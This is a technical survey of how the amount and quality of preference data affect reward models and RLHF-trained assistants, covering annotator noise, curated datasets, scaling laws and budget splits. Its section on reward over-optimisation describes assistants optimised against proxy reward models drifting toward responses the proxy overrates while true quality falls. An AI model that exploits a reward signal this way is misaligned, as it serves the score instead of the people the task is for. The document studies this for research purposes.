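Meta disclosed less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies for details such as how many human preferences each developer had collected. For Llama 4, he found no number, only vague statements about the data. One of these repeats word for word a sentence from the Llama 3.1 model card about combining vendors' human-generated data with synthetic data to reduce safety risks. Chalkidis found a similar decline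 in disclosure at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose early papers had also been informative. He suggests several possible causes, including commercial secrecy and the growing use of model-generated feedback.

Llama 2 is the only Llama release with published totals for both demonstrations and comparisons. Its numbers are a poor guide to Meta's current practice because the company has moved to a new model family, which it announced in April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*.

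## Reward-model accuracy: more comparisons and larger models

The Llama 2 team's reward models were still improving at 1.4 million comparisons. Since then, some developers have trained reward models on tens of millions of pairs, and others have gotten good results with about ten thousand carefully prepared pairs. Adding pairs helps less when the labels are unreliable, the two responses are nearly equal in quality, the prompts are too narrow, or the reward model is too small to score the answers accurately.

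### The noise ceiling

A reward model's measured accuracy is how often it agrees with annotators' labels, so errors in the labels limit it. Suppose each pair has a true preference and the labels match it 80% of the time. A perfect reward model then scores 80%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A model that predicts the true preference 90% of the time matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so it scores 74%. Improving that model from 90% to 100% true accuracy therefore raises its measured accuracy by only six points.

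Disagreement between annotators gives an estimate of the labels' error rate, which can't be observed directly. If all pairs are equally hard and each annotator is independently right with probability a, two annotators agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so a is about 0.84, and the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy is about 84%. At the other extreme, if annotators always agree on some pairs and guess on the rest, the ceiling is only 73%. A reward model that scores 73% on these labels could therefore be as good as possible under the second assumption, or wrong on about one pair in six under the first.

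Using several annotators per pair raises the accuracy ceiling, but much less for near-ties. If single labels are right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. If single labels are right only 60% of the time, reaching 94% takes about 59 annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes on closer pairs. They choose the better response with probability σ(β·gap), where the gap is the difference in true scores. With β at 1, they are right 95% of the time when the gap is 3 and 55% of the time when it is 0.2.

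The ceiling also falls as the systems under comparison improve. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) measured this for computer-generated speech. Individual listeners agreed with the majority 88.7% of the time on recordings with many audible faults, but only 76.4% of the time on recordings from commercial systems. When the researchers randomly split the fifteen listeners for each pair of commercial recordings into halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time, so even fifteen votes were not enough for a stable label.

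*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs that five designers compared, gives two estimates of the highest accuracy a model could reach on it. The first is the average share of designers who voted with the majority, 74.1%. The second is 76.7%, the score of a model that is always right on pairs with a clear majority and guesses on the others. This score implies that the designers were closely split on almost half of the pairs. *TASTE* advises treating any accuracy above 78% as probably the result of an error, such as test data leaking into training.

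Random errors do less harm in training data than in test data. If annotators choose the better kind of response 80% of the time, the reward-model loss is lowest when the two scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The model then predicts an 80% chance that an annotator will choose the better response, but it ranks that response first every time. With enough data, a reward model can therefore be more accurate than its labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that randomly reversing labels did not affect reward models' performance until the share of reversed labels passed a threshold. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated noise that reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels and found that more data still helped in much the same way.

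Consistent labeling errors don't average out as more comparisons are added. If annotators regularly mistake length for quality, more of their labels will strengthen the reward model's preference for long answers.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, avoided the cost of annotators by using votes on Stack Exchange. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the preferred response. This gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these for a single pass and tracked the reward-model loss on twelve test sets. The trends differed by type of test:

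| Type of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: noticing planted errors or off-topic answers | improved | improved | improved |
| Objective: recognising correct answers in coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | no improvement | weak improvement on two of six tests, worse on some harder ones | improved on all six |
| Subjective: predicting which response people or GPT-4 preferred | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |

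Wang and colleagues suspect that writing style explains part of the flat subjective curves. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the validation pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group but kept rising logarithmically with the amount of data on the second. Much of the later training thus corrected the model's early habit of favoring longer answers, which could raise its loss on tests whose labels favor them.

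To check, the researchers fitted a formula that combined the model's scores with the length and formatting of the responses. After this adjustment for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. The adjustment made little difference on a test that used trained annotators, where the curve was also flat, so style can be only part of the explanation.

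The choice of site affected accuracy more than the range of subjects did. A 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange reached 76.7% accuracy on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 66.1% for as many pairs from Quora and 59.5% for as many from Reddit. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum gave 75.0%. The narrower range of prompts lowered accuracy only slightly, perhaps because voters on different Stack Exchange forums reward similar qualities.

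### Curated and uncurated pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs, many labelled by models, and tried to separate the good labels from the bad. Human annotators first checked a small set, using search engines to verify facts and running code to test it. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on the results, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs to label next. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, the team used reward models to find doubtful labels and language models to recheck them, with no further human work. This left 26 million pairs.

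In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. With curated data, the average score kept rising as the team added pairs. The team's 8B model overtook the previous best open reward model, which had 70B parameters, after training on only 290,000 curated pairs. The finished 8B model averaged 85.8 over seven tests, 12 points above the 70B model.

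The team also compared ways of checking the labels in the first round. Curation by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, the benefit of human work depended on the information and tools available:

| Human curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
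| They also see a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| They also follow a checking procedure and use outside tools | 74.2 |

Each row used a different sample of pairs, which alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is therefore not clear evidence that they helped, but the gain from the full procedure is too large for sampling differences to explain.

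Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them to the training data also raised the 8B model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. A related experiment in *WorldPM* suggests some caution about such gains. *WorldPM* used an existing reward model to find forum pairs whose labels it strongly disagreed with, and trained a new model on those pairs alone. The new model scored only 15.8% on RewardBench, a test of chat, safety and reasoning. This means it had learned almost the opposite preferences, so its training labels were not simply random. *WorldPM* argues that filtering with a reward model copies that model's preferences instead of removing noise. Skywork's human-checked examples reduce this risk but don't rule it out.

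How much filtering helps also depends on how good the source already is. In *WorldPM*, filtering raised the RewardBench score of the model trained on Quora data from 69.0% to 85.4%, but raised the score of the model trained on Stack Exchange data only from 84.4% to 84.9%.

The Skywork results also help explain *WorldPM*'s flat subjective curves. Skywork's 8B Llama model scored 77.3% on a test of preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. *WorldPM*'s 7B model scored about 63% on the same preferences after training on 2 million forum pairs. The test's noise ceiling must therefore be well above 63%, and the forum votes probably lacked information about what these users wanted.

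### Ten thousand careful ratings

NVIDIA took the opposite approach and put more effort into each example. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most and dropped samples with large disagreements. The team and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79 in the final dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that rise follows automatically from discarding ratings that disagreed.

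The count of 10,000 pairs understates the information in the data, because three people rated five qualities of each response, producing about 320,000 individual ratings. The reward model also learned to predict the five ratings directly, so its training data included how much better one response was than the other and in what respect.

HelpSteer2 trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on each of four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2 data scored 88.8%. The scores were 79.1% for Open Assistant, which was annotated by volunteers, 73.9% for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset roughly ten times as large as HelpSteer2, and 66.1% for the first HelpSteer. Training NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 base model on the HelpSteer2 data raised the score to 92.0%.

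By 2025, RewardBench was no longer a good guide to which reward models were best. The Skywork team found that raising a score on it from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve results on newer tests. These include RM-Bench, which contrasts correct answers with subtly wrong ones in different styles, and JudgeBench, which contrasts right and wrong answers to hard questions.

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 comparisons, including some from annotators with science degrees, programming experience or fluency in languages other than English. At least three people judged each comparison, and the team excluded near-ties from training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on their own data and on three older datasets. Training on the best older dataset gave 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. The multilingual part of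 HelpSteer3, with only 8,063 comparisons, gave 82.4% and 69.4%, and the English part gave 79.9% and 73.7%.

Training on all of HelpSteer3 gave only 78.5% and 68.9%, so combining the parts was worse than using either one. The two parts seem to train reward models to weigh style differently. Both reward models preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the rate fell to 59.8% for the English-trained model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one. The team chose its best models by their test scores, which probably inflates those scores slightly. Still, this is a clear case in which five times as many careful labels made a reward model less accurate.

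The annotators' criteria also mattered. A model trained only on the programming comparisons scored poorly (54.8%) on JudgeBench's coding questions, which test only whether it can recognise correct code. The team had asked annotators to consider code comments and style as well as correctness.

### Small sets on large models

The HelpSteer3 and Skywork reward models reached similar scores with very different amounts of data:

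| Training data | Starting model | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | about 8,000 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | about 32,000 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 26 million | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26 million | 92.8 | 80.0 |

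The two teams' scores for one older model differ by one or two points, so small differences between their results mean little. The 70B models, trained on a few thousand or tens of thousands of pairs, roughly matched Qwen3-8B trained on 26 million. Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on 26 million, scored much higher than all of them, so a large base model does not always make up for less data.

A large model can learn from few pairs because it already has much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer. To choose between two explanations of a chemical reaction, a reward model must tell which one is right. If its base model has learned enough chemistry, a few thousand pairs can teach it to give correct explanations higher scores. A small model without that knowledge has to rely on clues such as length and tone, or learn the chemistry from the preference pairs. Learning it that way would take many pairs,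 because each one carries only one label.

*WorldPM* includes a more direct comparison, because its authors trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on human preference datasets of different sizes. The smaller one is HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs after they reduced its ratings to preferences. The larger one, from the RLHFlow project, has about 800,000. The table gives the accuracy of reward models without any forum training, adjusted for style:

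| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 63.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics | 71.0 | 79.0 | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| Planted factual errors | 78.3 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 85.7 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 63.3 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 60.5 |

On knowledge questions, the large model trained on the small dataset beat the small model trained on the large dataset, as one would expect if the base model supplies the knowledge. On mathematics, the larger model alone added almost nothing, while the larger dataset added eight or nine points at both model sizes. The larger dataset also lowered accuracy on harmlessness at both sizes. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the dataset's effects may come from the kinds of pairs it contains.

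Cheap preference pairs from forums can replace some human pairs. When the 72B model started from *WorldPM*'s forum training, its mathematics score with the 7,000 human pairs rose from 69.9% to 77.2%, just below the score it reached with 800,000 human pairs and no forum training. With the 800,000 pairs, forum training added 3.7 points.

Larger models also bring diminishing returns. With the same 26 million pairs, the Skywork team's Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 over the seven tests. The 8B Llama model averaged 85.8, so the choice of base model can matter more than a fourfold difference in size. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports a similar pattern for code reward models, with RM-Bench scores of 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

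A much larger model without preference training may be no better at ranking responses than a small one with it. *RMGAP* (2026) tested reward models on a wide range of preferences. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was only prompted to rank responses scored 69.8%, and Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model scored 70.0%. The small model's rankings were also far more consistent.

### Reward models that reason first

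A generative reward model writes out its judgment as text, often after some reasoning. HelpSteer3 trained one from a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. With all the HelpSteer3 data, it scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5% and 68.9% for the ordinary 70B reward model. It apparently made better use of the mixed data, although the two starting models also differ. Averaging 32 judgments raised its scores to 84.0% and 78.6%. Even a single judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation as an ordinary reward score, so using these models in reinforcement learning requires much more compute.

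Written criteria may reduce the number of examples a judge needs. *CDRRM* (2026) trained one model to write criteria for each prompt and another to judge responses by them. The judge improved markedly as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, but showed no clear gain beyond that, up to 20,000. The researchers suggest that explicit criteria make the task much easier to learn.

In the most systematic comparison of model sizes, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two short stories. They first trained a 32B model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. It agreed with Reddit voters on 79% of new pairs, and then labelled about 21,800 more pairs for training the smaller judges. Some judges answered immediately, and others reasoned first.

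The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The judges that answered immediately were trained by SFT rather than reinforcement learning, and the training method made a large difference. An untrained 4B judge that reasoned agreed with the 32B model's labels 60.0% of the time. Imitating the larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%.

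The 4B judge's 83.2% also can't be compared directly with the 32B model's 79%, because the first measures agreement with a single model's labels and the second measures agreement with people's votes. A single model's labels are more consistent than the votes of many Reddit users, so a judge can reach a higher accuracy on them. The more accurate judges also didn't necessarily produce better writers. When Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the less accurate ones, which answered immediately, gave better results in seven of eight comparisons, as rated by the 32B model.

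## What more preference data adds to the finished assistant

More comparisons usually make a reward model more accurate, but some of that gain can be lost when the assistant is trained against it. In Raychev and colleagues' work, less accurate judges produced better story writers. Training can push the assistant towards responses that the reward model overrates, or the reward model can become more accurate about differences that hardly affect training.

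### Reward over-optimization

When developers optimise an assistant against a reward model, its responses usually improve at first. Past some point, the responses get worse even though the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called reward over-optimisation. Measuring this with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter assistant against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

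They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n responses, like rejection sampling, but without training on it. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases they measured how far the responses had moved from the starting assistant's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised assistant's responses, of log(p/p_start), where p is a response's probability under the optimised assistant and p_start its probability under the starting one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n. With the distance d defined as √KL, the gold score followed these formulas:

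best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain over the starting assistant, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α sets how quickly responses improve at first, and β (unrelated to the β in DPO) sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

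One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored that sentence at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. From 30,000, the proxy picked an answer about potholes that the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and this experiment cannot measure the harm from optimising against them.

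### A curve with numbers

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape:

| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak lies at d = α/(2β), and its height is α²/(4β). A better proxy with β = 0.2 would raise the peak to 1.25 and move it to about n = 1,400. Most of that improvement would need no extra sampling, since the better proxy already gives 1.20 at n = 147.

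For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The exponential makes small changes in β matter more. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a KL of 7 to 20.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved, the larger ones generally faster.

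Repeating the comparisons made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655. By contrast, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating demonstrations greatly improved their reasoning models.

Gao and colleagues also derived the expected effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training, as Meta did for Llama 2. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β·d, and so does going from four to eight, so each additional round adds less. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a later analysis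 by Wolf and colleagues with the same pattern of slower over-optimization and shrinking gains.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. But the rise and fall is not inevitable, because the damage comes from errors that favor particular kinds of response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Although all its scores are wrong, it still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n sampling against it never makes them worse.

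### A law for the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 study lacked. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, and their proxies were Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, and searched for the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. This peak score followed a + b·√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants.

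The law comes from treating optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses is on average about σ·√(2·log m) better than a typical one. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so even perfect use of the labels cannot do better than picking the best of those 2M. Limiting the KL divergence to K similarly caps the gain at σ·√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so the gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)).

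Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds 0.42b to the peak, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 adds 0.37b. The gain therefore shrinks even when measured per tenfold increase, unlike the gain from mathematics demonstrations in Raghavendra and colleagues' power laws.

The evidence for slow growth in general is stronger than for this exact shape. With the 0.6B proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R² = 0.992), and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to √M explained 80.3%, and in proportion to M, 57.1%. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, however, the formula fit significantly better than the plain logarithm.

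The 2022 formulas take the proxy as given and describe the whole curve, including the decline. The 2026 law covers only the best achievable score, but it connects the number of comparisons, M, to how far developers should optimise, K. K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the labels' potential benefit, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Since K is about log n − 1 in best-of-n sampling, twice as many comparisons justify roughly twice as many samples. The law also has no threshold like the one near 2,000 comparisons in the 2022 experiment.

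Each training prompt in the experiment supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore partly measures the benefit of more varied prompts as well as of more comparisons. The number of parameter updates also rose, from one with the smallest dataset to 500 with the largest. No people labelled the pairs, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training an assistant.

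### Larger reward models, more samples and more prompts

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, did train assistants. The team, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, started with a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model after SFT and used reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They also varied how many responses the assistant generated for each prompt during PPO. The table gives average scores over five tests of mathematics, science, coding and knowledge:

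| Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model added 1.2 points with four responses per prompt. Quadrupling the number of responses added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and almost nothing with the larger one. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of open-ended chat, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. The team suspects that the larger one fitted noise in the preference labels.

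More prompts helped only briefly. The team collected over 200,000 for PPO, and the reward rose throughout training, but scores in mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance after training fell when the researchers used 20% or 50% of their newly collected prompts instead of 10%. They attribute the decline to a shortage of good prompts.

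Data for the reward model was more useful. Hou and colleagues trained mathematics reward models on up to 11,000 questions with 5 to 40 solutions each, then used them to choose among a model's answers. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions, and new questions helped more than additional solutions to old ones. But average scores on four reasoning tests rose much less after PPO training with n responses per prompt than when the reward model picked the best of n responses.

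Hou and colleagues found that larger assistants gained less from the 32B reward model. The average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the 9B assistant to 1.9 for the 200B one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with 1.2B and 6B assistants, whose gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A larger assistant starts with better responses, so a fixed reward model has fewer obvious faults to correct. Hou and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that large assistants would gain little from a reward model that improved along with them.

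### When a more accurate reward model makes no difference

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, predicts its usefulness. In the first test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. Their benchmark scores correlated with the quality of their picks at 0.87.

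In the second test, the team used 17 reward models to train the same assistant with PPO. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data had raised that to 60.3. Some of the PPO results were:

| Reward model's starting point | Its preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Assistant after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 38.0 |
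| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu (270,000 pairs) | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork (350,000 pairs) | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork (80,000 pairs) | 65.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork (350,000 pairs) | 72.9 | 54.5 |

Adding Skywork's 80,000 pairs to Tülu's 270,000 raised the reward model's score by eight points and the assistant's by one. The assistant's one-point gain may be noise, because another run with the same settings on the Tülu pairs alone gave an assistant that scored 60.3. Among reward models that started from a Tülu model and included the Tülu pairs in their training, all those that scored about 50 or higher produced assistants with nearly the same score.

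The most accurate reward model in the table barely improved the assistant. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but went through different post-training. Reward models trained only on Skywork's prompts also did worse, since PPO used Tülu's prompts. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with them.

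*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If an assistant's likely responses to a prompt score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but training will only weakly favor one over another. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the assistant's own responses. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. A less accurate reward model can therefore improve the assistant faster if its scores are more widely spread.

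The variance also depends on the assistant, because a reward model can give widely different scores to one assistant's typical responses and similar scores to another's. This could explain why the Llama-based reward models failed, although Malik and colleagues did not measure the variance of those models' scores.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

Meta moved its annotation budget to comparisons without testing other ways to split it. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested many splits in over 1,000 training runs, mainly on the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They covered summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics, one task at a time. They used totals of 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% were demonstrations and the rest preference pairs, with SFT first and DPO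 second.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more examples, results generally improved when preference pairs made up a larger share of the total, as long as some demonstrations remained. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs) did as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). In mathematics, though, even the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

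These budgets don't contradict the flat results from *RewardBench 2*. They stop at 20,000 examples, and Malik and colleagues' smallest set had 80,000 pairs.

DPO applied directly to a base model worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The researchers read 50 responses from each of several models and found that the base model often gave a bare answer with no working, even when told to reason step by step. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model showed some working but didn't use the required format, and its accuracy hardly improved. DPO can lower its loss by making rejected responses less likely, even if worked solutions remain uncommon. Lowering β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, helped slightly.

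Spending 10% of the same budget on demonstrations for SFT first solved most of the problem, because the model learned the format and DPO could then improve the solutions. The researchers report gains of 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K from spending even less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations. The benefit grew more gradually for following precise instructions, where the base model's style was closer to the target.

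The best split between demonstrations and preference data also depends on their prices. With GPT-4o as the annotator, a mathematics demonstration cost the team $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. For human annotation, they cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They recalculated the results for two tasks at price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Preference pairs remained the better purchase after some initial SFT, except with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper. All the models had under 10 billion parameters, and the team used GPT-4o to judge the summaries and helpfulness responses, so that model's biases may have influenced those results.

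The exact best ratio of demonstration to preference data may not matter much if several ratios do almost equally well. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the range of ratios that come within a chosen tolerance of the best result, and examines how that range shifts with the relative cost of the two kinds of data.

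The source of the preference pairs can matter more than how the budget is divided. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and machine-made pairs at equal cost. Machine-made pairs reached high win rates for $200 to $400. Human pairs caught up on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times as large, and never caught up on summarisation. Much of this gap comes from price. At the prices in *Balancing the Budget*, $300 buys about 270,000 labels from GPT-4o or 450 from people. But the human data also varied in quality, and one widely used source did substantially worse than another even after Banerjee and colleagues removed duplicates and restricted it to relevant subjects.

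## Open recipes: Tulu 3 and OLMo

Companies rarely release the data they use to train their assistants, so outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without part of its data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its post-training data, code and intermediate models. Its researchers have also run controlled experiments on mixtures of around a million demonstrations, far more than most academic studies use.

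### What Tülu 3's demonstrations contributed

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 base models. Of its 939,344 demonstrations, 36% were mathematics, 15% coding and 12% safety. The rest covered general chat, factual knowledge, languages other than English and following precise instructions. To set these proportions, the team first estimated how high the score for each skill could go by building the best mixture they could for that skill alone. They then combined the mixtures, added data for skills that lagged, and cut down the largest datasets.

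The team also trained models on smaller samples with the same proportions. The average score kept rising up to the full mixture, with a large gain on GSM8K, so scores had not plateaued at that size. The team stopped there because they had set other prompts aside for preference training. Larger samples presumably also meant more parameter updates, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because a separate test with an older mixture found no further gain beyond two passes over the data.

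Models trained on more of the mixture did worse on one test, TruthfulQA, which uses multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions. The team does not explain the drop. Preference training later raised the 8B model's score on this test from 46.8 to 56.1.

The team then removed one kind of data at a time and retrained the 8B model. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with chatbots. The persona data consists of problems in mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, which GPT-4o wrote to suit particular characters, such as a machine-learning researcher, drawn from a set of about 250,000.

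| Data removed | Examples removed (approx.) | Average of 12 tests | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics | 334,000 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Persona | 285,000 | 58.6 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Safety | 111,000 | 58.0 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |

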